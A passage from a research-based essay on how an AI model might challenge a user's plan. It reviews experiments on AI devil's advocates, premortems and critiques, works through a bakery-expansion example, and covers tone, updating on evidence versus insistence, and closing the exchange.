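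An earlier and larger experiment found no such improvement. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event, again with the facts divided among the members. Some groups had a facilitator built on GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. It encouraged everyone to contribute and kept track of pros and cons, but did not argue against the group's favourite. Groups with this facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without one. However, 23% of the groups with the AI facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups with no facilitator and 30% of groups with a human one. These differences were not significant. Participants found the AI more distracting than the human.

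The groups mostly failed to use what they had learned. Alsobay and colleagues calculated that 63% of the groups with the AI facilitator would have chosen the best city if they had added up the pros and cons they mentioned. Instead they gave extra weight to facts about the city that every member had favoured at the start. A well-timed objection to that city might have helped, but this facilitator was not designed to make one.

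The better result in the later experiment could be due to dissent or timing, since the earlier facilitator spoke at set times and never objected, but the tasks also differed in an important way. Every member in the earlier city task began with information favouring the same wrong option, while one member of each group in the later hiring task began with information favouring the right one. The pilot-selection experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues showed how much one such member can help. The later experiment also used a newer model and smaller groups.

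Two Google DeepMind studies show why quick agreement alone is an unreliable sign of whether to challenge a plan. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided a real budget of $7,200 among charities, with five minutes for each discussion. The first study compared three models as facilitators. The second compared two facilitation styles against having no facilitator, and neither style significantly increased consensus. There was little room for an increase, because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion.

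One of the two styles used a list of ways discussions go wrong. Its most common reason for intervening, recorded 636 times, was that members had given no justification or had agreed too early. But people can agree quickly because a choice is easy or because they share the same values, and dividing money among good causes has no correct answer for them to miss. The lack of a gain in consensus also does not count against structured dissent, because structured dissent aims at better decisions and may well reduce agreement along the way.

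The facilitators did change where the money went. The share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the list-based facilitator than with none. Parisi and colleagues think this happened partly because the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them. An assistant could influence a user in a similar way by choosing which of her options to question, even if each objection were fair. That is a reason to apply the same triggers to every option, including the assistant's own suggestions.

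### What interruptions cost, and who resists them

Participants in the DeepMind studies generally preferred having a facilitator, but their most common complaint about the one that summarised was that it interrupted too much. The burden of interruptions depends on their quality as well as their frequency. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures this burden for assistants that ask clarifying questions. Each question counts as one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable, for example because the user had already answered it. When human judges compared conversations with the same number of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

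Zhang and colleagues then limited eight models to between one and three questions per customer-service task. The limits reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%, and the models kept 86% to 94% of their score with unlimited questions. Having the model check each question against a record of earlier answers reduced the demand by another 13%. The users were simulated and the questions were requests for information, so these percentages are weak evidence about objections, but the approach is easier to transfer. An assistant could limit itself to one or two challenges per plan, use them for the most serious flaws, and first check that the user's notes do not already deal with the point.

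*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) gives a better idea of how annoying a challenge might be. In the study, 24 people wrote short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot and with six versions that deliberately made them work harder. The version closest to a challenge replied only with questions about the user's premises. It added 2.96 minutes to a task that took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot. Participants felt much more ownership of what they wrote with this version and remembered far more of it, but they were also more frustrated. One participant who already knew what to argue wanted supporting information and got more questions instead.

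Some users also worked around the obstacles. When one version required prompts of at least 20 words, a participant padded ordinary requests with strings of repeated letters. A user who must answer an objection before getting her letter to the bank could likewise type anything to dismiss it, losing time without fixing the flaw.

The people who would gain most from a challenge may be the least willing to put up with one. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) suggested this in *Drag or Traction* after watching six designers use an AI tool that sometimes hid words, delayed its answers or replied in metaphors. One designer rejected all of these obstacles as annoying, but copied the tool's ideas word for word when there were none. Others enjoyed the obstacles, and one compared the metaphors to a game. This is only a hypothesis, because the study had six participants, who all met the obstacles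 in the same order. The study also tested garbled output, which is more irritating than a clear objection.

In a larger set of experiments with broadly similar results, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an AI's arguments more easily persuaded people who scored low on need for cognition, the inclination to think hard. Such users may be quick to accept an assistant's praise for a weak plan. They may also give up a sound plan too easily after a mistaken objection, so false alarms could harm them more than other users.

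Kocaballi and colleagues recommend letting users opt out, because people abandon tools whose obstacles they cannot avoid. But the users who most need a challenge would probably be the first to switch it off. The decision rule has the same weakness, because it favours silence with these users when their resistance makes a fix less likely. With them, an assistant could challenge only expensive steps that cannot be undone. In the earlier example, if resistance cut the chance of a fix from 30% to 10%, a challenge would still be worthwhile for any flaw that would cost more than $3,000.

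## Choosing the form of the challenge and writing it

An assistant with good reason to challenge a plan can criticise an assumption, as a devil's advocate does, or set out a rival plan that rests on the opposite assumption, as in dialectical inquiry. It can ask questions and leave the reasoning to the user. It can also suggest a premortem, in which the user imagines that the plan has failed and explains why.

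| Form | What the assistant needs | What the user receives | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique of assumptions | The plan and a reason to doubt one of its assumptions | An objection to check or answer | People working alone have made better decisions after reading a critique |
| Rival plan | Enough knowledge of the user's options to write a credible alternative | Two plans that rest on opposite assumptions | The contrast shows which assumption the choice depends on |
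| Questions | The plan and some idea of what it leaves out | Something to work out or look up | The user often has the missing facts |
| Premortem | The plan | An instruction to imagine failure and explain it | It reduces overconfidence, and the user supplies the objections |

The experiments with human groups did not show whether a critique or a counterplan works better, so a designer has to choose on other grounds, such as who holds the relevant facts and how much effort the user must make. An assistant needs some reason to doubt the plan to write a good critique, but it can suggest a premortem while knowing very little. A user can read a critique in half a minute, but a premortem helps only if she takes the time to do it.

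### The evidence on premortems

The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem in 2007 as an exercise for project teams. The leader explains the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly, and everyone writes down possible reasons alone. Members then take turns reading out one reason at a time until all are listed, and the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The online chapter *The premortem* retells one of Klein's examples, in which a member of a military project who had been silent pointed out that the team's algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field.

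Klein supported the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Imagining that an event had already happened led participants to give about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. *The premortem* says Klein overstated this result when he wrote that the exercise makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons.

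Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. According to the summary in *The premortem*, 178 university students in five experimental conditions assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. These figures concern confidence, not the quality of the plan, so the larger drop is an improvement only if the students were overconfident to begin with.

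The effect does not seem to require a group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, showed students an email that gave them five days to change their university password after a possible security breach. Among 53 students, confidence in this plan fell more after they imagined its complete failure than after they imagined its success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment with 43 students found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and in a group. This is encouraging for an assistant with a single user, although such a small sample could easily miss a moderate difference.

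A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which *The premortem* also describes, gives better evidence that premortems improve plans. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new kind of fuse to a torpedo and to recommend changes. A panel rated the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and proposed more effective changes. They were also better at spotting the rare, severe risks that the planners of the real project had missed. But these participants had seen many projects go wrong. Someone opening her second shop has fewer failures to draw on, and may imagine only the obvious ones.

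People can also explain an imagined failure in a way that excuses them. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reported three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. However, it also led people to blame more of the failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and it did not affect whether they acted to improve their results.

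Teams, too, can identify problems without acting on them. In Roose, Lehman and Veinott's (2023) *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons why their game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, yet few teams simplified their designs. An assistant that suggests a premortem should therefore ask the user for at least one cause they could have prevented, and then for a change to the plan.

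### From a plan to an objection

To show how an assistant might write a challenge, we can use a plan with simpler arithmetic than the clinic's. Suppose a bakery owner wants to open a second shop near a railway station. The shop would cost $12,000 a month in rent, wages and other fixed costs, and each customer would bring in $4 after the cost of ingredients. She expects 3,600 customers a month, the number her first shop serves now. The second shop would then make a profit of 3,600 × $4 − $12,000 = $2,400 a month. The lease runs for a year, and she has given the assistant the first shop's sales records since it opened.

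The assistant should begin by restating the plan and its goal in a sentence or two, so that she can correct any misunderstanding before she reads the objection. The goal also determines what counts as failure. If she wants the second shop to add to her income, it needs more than 3,000 customers a month, its break-even point. If she needs $2,000 a month from it to repay a loan, it needs 3,500, and a shortfall of only 3% would make the plan fail.

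Next, the assistant works backwards from the result and lists what has to be true for the shop to make $2,400. For each assumption, it can calculate how wrong the owner would have to be for the gain to disappear.

| Assumption | Her figure | Figure at which the gain disappears | Basis for her figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers a month | 3,600 | 3,000 (17% lower) | The first shop's current trade |
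| Earnings per customer | $4.00 | $3.33 (17% lower) | The first shop's sales records |
| Fixed costs a month | $12,000 | $14,400 (20% higher) | Written quotes and current wages |
| Customers who switch from the first shop | None | 600 (17% of the forecast) | None given |

The assistant then ranks the assumptions by importance and doubt, as Mitroff and Emshoff had managers do. They are about equally important, because an error of 17% to 20% in any of them would wipe out the gain, but some are clearly more doubtful than others. The owner has quotes for the costs, while her customer forecast is based on a shop in another part of town that has had years to attract regulars. The number of customers who would switch to a shop near the station is also uncertain, though she could easily ask them at the counter.

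A designer can write this ranking into a model's instructions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt for forecasting questions that tells a model to find causal factors that are both uncertain and "high-leverage", meaning that a mistake about them would change the forecast most. The model has to phrase each factor as a neutral factual question and give two contradictory answers. For the bakery, the question might be whether a new shop near the station will draw as many customers in its first year as the established shop does now. Writing out both answers makes it harder for the model to skip the one the owner would not like.

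The assistant should first look for evidence in what the user has provided. Suppose the sales records show the first shop averaged 2,700 customers a month in its first year, 25% below the forecast for the new shop. At that level, the new shop would bring in $10,800 a month and lose $1,200 a month, or $14,400 over the year's lease. The assistant should also look for evidence that favours the plan. The station may have far more passers-by than the first shop's street did, and the bakery now has a reputation that it lacked when it opened.

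The strongest objection is the one most likely to be true among those that would change the decision. The owner has assumed that a new shop will start with the trade her first one took years to build. The assistant should end with an observation that would settle the matter and a threshold for judging it. The new shop would break even at about 115 customers a day over 26 trading days. The owner could count the customers entering a similar shop near the station on several weekdays and a Saturday. If that shop serves 200 people a day, the objection is much weaker, and the assistant should accept that. Users can deal with a mistaken objection much more easily when it comes with a test.

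### The bakery challenge in four forms

A critique of the assumption could read:

> Your plan needs 3,000 customers a month to cover its costs, and you expect 3,600 from the start. Your first shop averaged 2,700 a month in its first year, according to your sales records. At that level, the new shop would lose $1,200 a month. The station may be busier than your first shop's street, so I'd count the customers at a similar shop there before you sign. You would need about 115 a day to break even.

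The critique gives the owner the whole argument, and she can check it against her own records. But it covers only what the assistant noticed. If her head baker is planning to leave and the assistant doesn't know, the critique will omit that.

The rival plan starts from the opposite assumption:

> Your plan depends on enough people near the station buying from you. An alternative is to treat that as unknown and test it first. You could rent a market stall near the station for three months, sell the same products, and record how many customers are new to you. You would then sign a lease only if the results suggest that a shop would attract at least 3,000 new customers a month. If your forecast is right, you would lose about $7,200 in gains by waiting. I don't know what a stall would cost. Market customers may also differ from commuters, so it would help to open on weekday mornings if you can.

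The owner can now compare the cost of each mistake. If she opens the shop and it draws 2,700 customers a month, she loses $14,400 over the lease. If it would have drawn 3,600, the stall delays three months of gains at $2,400 each. Suppose the stall covers its own costs and reliably shows which figure is right. With p as the chance that 2,700 is the right one, the stall is the better choice when

p × $14,400 > (1 − p) × $7,200

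which is true when p is above one third. If the stall itself lost $1,800 over the three months, p would have to be above about 42%. An owner who is fairly sure of her forecast could reasonably read this and sign the lease.

The assistant could instead put the same point as questions:

> How many customers a month did your first shop have in its first year? Why do you expect the new one to start with more? If it started with the same number, how long could you cover the loss?

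These questions contain no claim that the assistant could get wrong. They also let the owner find the figure of 2,700 herself, which may make it harder to dismiss. But she might answer from memory that the first year was "about three thousand" and never open the file. She might also resent having to guess the assistant's point when it already has the figure.

A premortem asks for more imagination:

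> Imagine it is a year from now. The station shop has closed, and your first shop is paying off its debts. Write down the most likely reasons, including at least one that you could have prevented. Then pick one to check before you sign, and tell me what you would change in the plan.

This version is the most likely to bring up the head baker, because it draws on everything the owner knows. It is also the least reliable at getting her to look at the customer forecast, since she might write about staff, ovens and a wet winter instead. The assistant could let her finish, then bring up the forecast if she has left it out.

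A standard premortem pushes only towards doubt, which is a problem if the plan is sound. The premortem prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* instead has the model imagine that the consensus forecast was far too high, then that it was far too low, and explain each mistake. The owner could likewise imagine that she turned down the lease and another bakery did well on the same site. Explaining that bakery's success might show her what to look for in the location.

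### Experiments with AI critics

In the earliest of these experiments, Chiang, Lu and colleagues' *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), 350 people in 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a short profile of the defendant and a prediction from an AI model the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. Most groups also had one of four versions of a devil's advocate built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones. Each version argued against either the AI's prediction or the view most group members held at first, and either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part in the discussion, objecting when someone's reasoning supported the view it was arguing against.

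Only the advocate that joined the discussion and argued against the AI's prediction made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations and barely reached significance. Because the study tested four styles of advocate, this result could easily be due to chance. Neither style that argued against the group's own majority had a significant effect, and these two are the closest match to an assistant that criticises a user's plan. People may give up a machine's suggestion more readily than their own.

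More recent evidence comes from a task in which people did have their own plan. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro asked 45 design students to redesign a website that residents use to tell their city about potholes, graffiti and similar problems. After a first draft, a third of the students simply reflected on their work. Another third read step-by-step written guidance on finding conflicts between the people the site would affect. The rest received objections from an AI agent whose instructions contained much the same steps. The agent posted four objections in the voices of people such as residents or city staff, let the student mark which were useful, and then posted four more.

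| Average per student | Reflection alone | Written guidance | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration of what makes the design effective (out of 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |

Written guidance and the agent increased reconsideration equally, and both led to significantly more editing than reflection alone. A good set of instructions for examining one's own plan may therefore provide much of the benefit of an AI critic. The agent's advantage was its concrete objections. Three of the 15 students with written guidance neither added nor revised anything, and one of them said it would take a day or two to work out what the conflicts were. When the agent objected that older residents might not use computers or smartphones, a student who had planned for a chatbot to answer every question changed the plan so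 that it could pass people on to the city's call centre.

Han and Martelaro describe their findings as exploratory, with only 15 students in each group. They counted changes and asked students to rate their own designs, and those ratings did not differ significantly. The experiment shows that both forms of challenge got people to revise their plans, but not that the revised plans were better.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared prompts about assumptions with prompts about what might go wrong in an experiment on reviewing an AI's work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's draft and its execution plan, the list of steps the AI proposed to follow. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify what the AI had assumed at one or more steps. A second had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen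 if it changed or failed, an exercise similar to a small premortem. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

Participants prompted to look for assumptions were the least likely to accept flawed work, and those prompted to consider what might go wrong were the most likely. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group without a prompt. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, gave the opposite ranking for accuracy. In that analysis, the odds of a correct judgement were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt.

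The adjusted analysis also made the tasks with planted errors look easier, although participants had done worse on them. A variable coded backwards could explain both reversals. If so, the assumptions prompt improved accuracy. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is not a good reason to choose either prompt. It is a reason to be cautious about combining them, because participants rated the combination more helpful than either prompt alone, but it did not make them significantly more accurate.

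The evidence on questions is less direct. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared four kinds of assistant in a study of 85 participants, who learned an academic concept and solved a logic puzzle. People learned most from an assistant that gave guided hints, without a proportional rise in frustration. They learned least from a standard chatbot, although they felt they understood a great deal after using it. Learning a concept is different from judging a plan, but a hint is a promising compromise for the bakery owner. A hint such as "Compare your forecast with the first year in your sales records" shows her where to look and leaves the comparison to her.

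Questions probably also work better when they draw on knowledge of the user's field. Von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, built two tools that generate questions, one about works of art and the other about privacy risks in AI products. A question about art might be whether the user's interpretation of a picture changes when they learn that the artist made it during a revolution. The researchers suspect that a bare "Why?" would have achieved less, but they did not test one. Some participants who knew the subject well found the challenges condescending or redundant, while some novices treated the tools as experts.

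For a designer who needs one default, I would recommend a short critique that questions a single assumption and suggests a way to check it.

 

People working alone have made better decisions after reading written critiques, which take little of the user's time. A hint is better when the decisive fact is in the user's own files or memory. A rival plan is worth the extra reading when the user has considered only one option and could try a cheaper one first. A premortem is most worthwhile when the user knows the business far better than the assistant does and they have time to do it properly.

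### Ways to write a bad challenge

Any of these forms can produce a generic objection. "Have you considered the competition?" applies as well to a bakery as to a clinic or a bookshop, and the owner can answer yes without learning anything. If an objection would fit just as well in a reply to a different user, it needs a fact from this user's plan. "The first shop averaged 2,700 customers a month in its first year" is specific to her plan because it comes from her records.

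Models can also easily write twenty objections, and the most important one is easy to miss in a long list. Students in Han and Martelaro's experiment attached 125 labels to the agent's objections, and about half of the labels were "useful" and a quarter were "not useful". One student felt that the objections made the whole design seem worthless, "because they criticize me in every aspect I think of". Other users may treat every objection as a task and add a feature for each one without asking whether the plan still makes sense. The assistant should start with the objection that could change the decision and offer the rest only if the user wants them.

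Invented facts do more damage, because the user may act on them. An assistant might write that most second bakeries near stations close within 18 months, which sounds like evidence but may have no source. The risk is especially high when the assistant writes the premortem itself, since a vivid story about a rival chain opening next door can make an invented event seem likely. Objections voiced by imaginary customers have a similar weakness. Han and Martelaro caution that their agent could raise concerns people might have but could not show how common or important those concerns were.

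Critics can lose credibility without saying anything false. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the devil's advocate sometimes kept asking groups to consider information that was not in the defendants' profiles. Participants made fun of it for this, and they began to ignore it when it repeated itself. An assistant should make clear whether each claim comes from the user's files, a source it can name or its own guesswork. Before sending the challenge, it should check every figure against the files and remove any it cannot trace.

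A weak rival plan can make the user more confident in her original one. If the assistant suggests that the bakery owner keep her one shop and "focus on marketing", she will rightly see that this has no budget and no clear way to raise her income. Her own plan then looks good by comparison, though nobody has examined its customer forecast. The assistant can also make a rival plan look too good by leaving out its drawbacks. The market stall looks almost free until she counts the three months of delay and the wages of whoever runs it.

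The rival plan should pursue the same goal over the same period as the original and give its costs in the same detail. The assistant should also state the conditions under which the original would do better. If it cannot write an alternative that a sensible owner might choose, it should criticise the original plan's assumption directly.

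## Presenting the challenge and returning the decision to the user

A sound objection can still fail if the bakery owner takes it as an insult, or if the assistant drops it as soon as she argues back. The exchange also has to end, and the assistant then needs to help her carry out whatever she has decided.

### Tone, praise and confidence

The most direct evidence on tone comes from *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (1995). Participants worked alone, in face-to-face groups or in groups connected by computer, and received a recommended decision with a written critique of it. Some read an objective, unemotional critique, and others read an emotional one, which the researchers called "carping". Those with the objective critique made better decisions. The face-to-face groups with the carping critique considered the fewest alternatives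 and reached the weakest solutions, yet they needed the fewest rounds of voting to agree.

Members of a group may unite against an irritating critic and stop examining the plan. A person alone with an assistant has nobody to unite with, so a harsh tone may do less damage. Still, the overall result favours objective criticism and includes people who worked alone.

Criticism can also be useful without being pleasant. In *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups*, a group member working secretly for the researchers typed either supportive or critical comments while the others suggested ideas. Anonymous groups with a critical member produced the largest number of comments and original solutions, although their ideas were no better on average. Groups were most satisfied when they had a supportive member and knew who had written what. A designer who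 chose an assistant's tone by user satisfaction alone would probably choose a supportive one and lose some of the extra ideas.

For the bakery, a carping objection might be, "It's hard to see how anyone could expect 3,600 customers a month from the start." An objective one would be, "Your first shop averaged 2,700 customers a month in its first year, and the new one needs 3,000 to break even." Both cast doubt on the same forecast, but the first is mostly about the owner's judgement, so she could answer it only by defending herself, while the second gives her two numbers to check.

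An assistant can also phrase an objection so gently that the user misses it. For example, the owner could read "You might want to give a little thought to customer numbers" as a routine reminder. Some people already fail to notice when an AI disagrees with them, so the assistant should state its disagreement plainly near the top of its reply.

That affects where praise should go. A doubt is easy to miss when it comes between three sentences about an exciting opportunity and a cheerful ending. The assistant should probably restate the plan, give the objection, and then mention strengths that bear on the decision. For example, it could tell the owner that her costs are well supported because they come from written quotes, so the customer forecast is the only part it would check. This praise shows her which figures she can leave alone. However, none of these experiments compared orders of praise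 and criticism, so this advice is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

The assistant should also state its confidence separately for each part of the argument. It can be sure of the 2,700 customers because the figure comes from the owner's sales records. It should be much less sure that the new shop will start as slowly, because it does not know how busy the station is. A single phrase such as "I'm fairly confident" would hide this difference, and the owner might then trust the guess about the station too much or the sales records too little.

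A percentage for the uncertain part may sound more precise than the evidence allows, so the assistant can instead give the probability at which the decision would change. Under the assumptions used earlier to compare the shop with a market stall, testing the site first was better if the chance of a slow first year was above one third. The owner can compare that figure with her own estimate. If she thinks the chance is one in ten, she and the assistant know that they disagree about how likely a slow first year is.

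### Telling new evidence from insistence

When the owner argues back, the assistant has to decide whether to change its view. Language models tend to give way to a user who simply keeps arguing, so the decision should not depend on how firmly or how often she replies. A workable test is whether the assistant would still have objected if her first message had included the content of her reply. If so, it should keep its view, and otherwise it should withdraw the objection.

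Probability theory gives the same rule in a more exact form:

odds of a slow start after the reply = odds before × (chance of this reply if the shop would start slowly ÷ chance of this reply if it would not)

Suppose the assistant puts the chance of a slow start at 40%, which is odds of 2 to 3. The owner then reports a customer count that is four times as likely at a site where the shop would start well as at one where it would start slowly. This divides the odds of a slow start by four, to 1 to 6, which is a chance of about 14%. That is below one third, so signing the lease is now the better choice.

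If she only says that she is certain, the odds should hardly move, because owners of shops that later start slowly are often certain too. If they are 90% as likely to be certain as other owners, the chance of a slow start falls from 40% to 37.5%, and testing first is still better. If she repeats herself, the chance should stay at 37.5%, because the second message adds no information. These numbers are invented, and an assistant would rarely calculate them, but they illustrate how it can give a reply some weight and still keep its recommendation.

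Consider first a reply with new evidence. The owner writes that she counted the customers at a sandwich shop opposite the station on four weekdays and a Saturday, and that it had about 200 a day. The assistant could answer:

> Given that, I no longer think the forecast is a reason to put off the lease. At 200 customers a day, the sandwich shop serves about 5,200 a month. You would break even with 3,000, a little under 60% of its trade, which seems realistic for a bakery people already know.

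In this answer, the assistant tells her what changed its view and how, without raising a new objection. An assistant that gives up one point and immediately finds another will look as if it wants to object whatever she says. It can still raise a second problem if that problem was serious enough to mention at the start, but it should not look for a weaker one to replace the objection it dropped.

Now suppose she has counted nothing and replies that she has been in this trade for eleven years and knows the shop will work. The assistant could answer:

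> You know the trade and the town far better than I do. I still think the forecast is the weak point, because I have no new information about how quickly the shop would fill. If you've seen other bakeries near a station start faster, I can rework the numbers with what you know. Otherwise, I can help you go ahead with a plan that allows for a slow start, such as asking the landlord for a break clause after six months.

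The assistant keeps its view without repeating the figures, which she has already read. It also gives her a chance to offer her experience as evidence. Eleven years in the trade may well have taught her something about new shops, but the assistant can't take that into account until she says what it is.

Tung and Quaddus describe three common ways of handling a conflict. In avoidance, people ignore or suppress the disagreement, as the assistant would if it suddenly wrote that the shop sounded likely to succeed. In a distributive strategy, one side tries to get its way at the other's expense, as the assistant would by repeating the 2,700 figure until she gave in. An integrative strategy looks for an outcome that satisfies both sides. The break clause does this because it lets her open her shop and, if it draws only 2,700 customers a month, leave after losing $7,200 instead of $14,400.

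Other replies change the goal but not the forecast. The owner might explain that she can afford to lose $14,400 in the first year and wants the site before a rival takes it. This gives the assistant no new information about customer numbers, but the objection may no longer matter because she is willing to accept a slow first year. The assistant should check that she has the right figure in mind and then accept her reason, since she knows best what she wants from the shop.

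### When to stop objecting

In the human groups that used devil's advocacy, criticism and revision often continued until both sides accepted the outcome. An assistant should not copy this, because the user would then need its consent to carry out her own plan. It should instead raise the objection once, respond once to her reply, and stop unless she brings new evidence, asks it to go on, or has plainly misunderstood the point.

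The rule for deciding whether to challenge a plan also shows why repeating a challenge is rarely worthwhile. In the earlier example, a first challenge had a 30% chance of getting the flaw fixed and saved $300 on average. If the owner has already read and rejected the objection, repeating it might have a 3% chance of changing anything. The expected saving is then $30, while the cost is still about $60, or higher because she is now annoyed.

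Repetition can also weaken later objections. *Cultivating Constructive Devil's Advocates*, advice for managers from Chief Learning Officer, warns that a person who always takes the contrary side becomes a "broken record". An assistant that mentions the customer forecast every time the owner asks about ovens or staff would soon have the same problem, and she might also ignore a new warning about food safety.

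A user's silence about an objection is harder to interpret than an argument against it. If she ignores the objection and asks for the letter to the landlord, she may have considered it and moved on, or she may never have noticed it. The assistant can check once, in a single sentence such as "I've assumed you're comfortable with the risk of a slow first year." It can write the letter in the same reply, since withholding it until she answers would obstruct her.

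The assistant may raise its objection again if it has a new reason to. For example, if the landlord raises the rent by $1,000 a month, the shop needs 3,250 customers to break even instead of 3,000, so the objection matters more. One more reminder is also reasonable if she comes back weeks later, on the day she is due to sign, and seems to have forgotten the risk.

### Showing that the user's input counted

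Stopping in time should limit annoyance, but it does little to restore the commitment that organised criticism can weaken. The most relevant evidence comes from *Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams* (Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza, 1995), which reports an experiment with management teams whose members already worked together. The researchers predicted that members would find a decision procedure fairer if their input was considered and they had influence over the result. A fairer procedure would make members more committed to the decision, more attached to the team and more trusting of its leader.

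The results supported these predictions. Perceived fairness explained only part of the effect on commitment, attachment and trust, so consideration and influence may also help in other ways. For example, members who have shaped a decision might understand it better or like it more.

In the management teams, members gave their input to a leader. The bakery owner makes the decision herself, so she already has all the influence she wants, but the assistant may not give her views consideration. If she explains why the station is different and the assistant ignores her explanation, she may reasonably conclude that it was never going to listen. That could damage her trust in the assistant more than her commitment to the shop, though Korsgaard and colleagues did not test this situation.

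The assistant can show that it considered her reply by saying what the reply changed, as in "I've raised the first-month forecast to 3,200 because of your count." A general acknowledgment such as "Thanks, that's helpful context" shows only that it received a message. When her reply changes nothing, the assistant can still name her reason and briefly explain why its view is the same.

Two papers on AI critics in groups suggest that being able to speak has limited value when nobody responds. In the first, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 48 people in twelve groups. The set-up matched their 2026 experiment with seniors and juniors, but without the private messages. The agent showed sympathy for the group's view before questioning it.

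| Average score out of 7 | Without AI | With AI counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the process, everyone | 5.10 | 5.55 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome, everyone | 5.31 | 5.89 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome, juniors | 4.08 | 4.96 |
| Psychological safety, everyone | 5.38 | 5.65 |
| Mental workload, everyone | 3.93 | 4.12 |

The increases in satisfaction were statistically significant, but those in psychological safety and workload were not. Both seniors and juniors were more satisfied, even though the agent argued against the seniors' preferred option. So regular criticism does not have to make people dislike a discussion, at least when the critic is courteous. But the experiment did not test a blunt version of the agent, so it cannot show that courtesy made the difference.

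The 2026 paper by Lee and colleagues appears to include the same twelve groups as the 2025 paper. In both, juniors' psychological safety with the AI counterarguments has an average of 4.08 and a spread of 2.15. The 2025 score for juniors' satisfaction with the outcome also equals the average of two scores in the 2026 paper. The later result for AI counterarguments is therefore probably the same result reported again rather than a replication.

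Another twelve groups in the 2026 paper used the version that also relayed juniors' private messages. Juniors rated their overall experience of the process at 3.79 without AI, 4.92 with AI counterarguments alone and 2.92 with the relay. Juniors with the relay typed more than those in the other discussions, though the difference could be due to chance. They rated their own influence at only 2.42. One junior had expected an opinion to get more recognition when it came from the AI, and felt intimidated when that did not happen.

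This fits the findings on management teams. The relay gave juniors another way to speak, but seniors often ignored its messages. Juniors whose agent wrote only its own counterarguments had less at stake when the group ignored a message, because the message was not theirs. The sample is too small to show how large these differences are.

Some juniors also disliked how the agent expressed their views, and one complained that it had put an idea too formally. An assistant that restates the bakery owner's reasons could likewise give her a tidier argument that she doesn't recognise. When it needs to record why she chose something, it should stay close to her own words and let her correct what it writes.

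Lee and colleagues suggest asking groups to register each counterargument before they vote, perhaps with a short reply or a checklist. They also give an example of a question an assistant could ask just before a group decides: "Which risk increases if we choose option A, and how will we manage it?" The group can answer this and still choose option A. A person deciding alone can do the same, without having to admit that the critic was right.

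### Closing the exchange and helping fully

The closing step should settle whose decision it is, which risks the user has accepted and what would be a good reason to reconsider. For the bakery, the assistant could write:

> You've decided to sign the lease for one year. You're accepting that the shop may start with about 2,700 customers a month, which would cost you about $1,200 a month. You said you could cover that from the first shop. I suggest we revisit the plan if the landlord wants more than a year, or if you still have fewer than 115 customers a day in the third month. Have I got anything wrong? Here is the letter to the landlord.

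If the owner returns next week for help with a job advertisement, the assistant can see from the record that she has already considered the forecast, and write the advertisement without bringing it up again. If the shop is half empty in its third month, the record gives her a threshold she accepted before investing money and pride in the shop, which makes escalation of commitment less likely.

Each condition for reopening the decision should apply while she can still act on it. Before signing, she can refuse a longer lease. By the third month, she can't avoid the rent unless she has a break clause, but she can change the opening hours or the number of staff. A threshold for the first week would mostly produce false alarms, because even a good shop may need time to attract regular customers.

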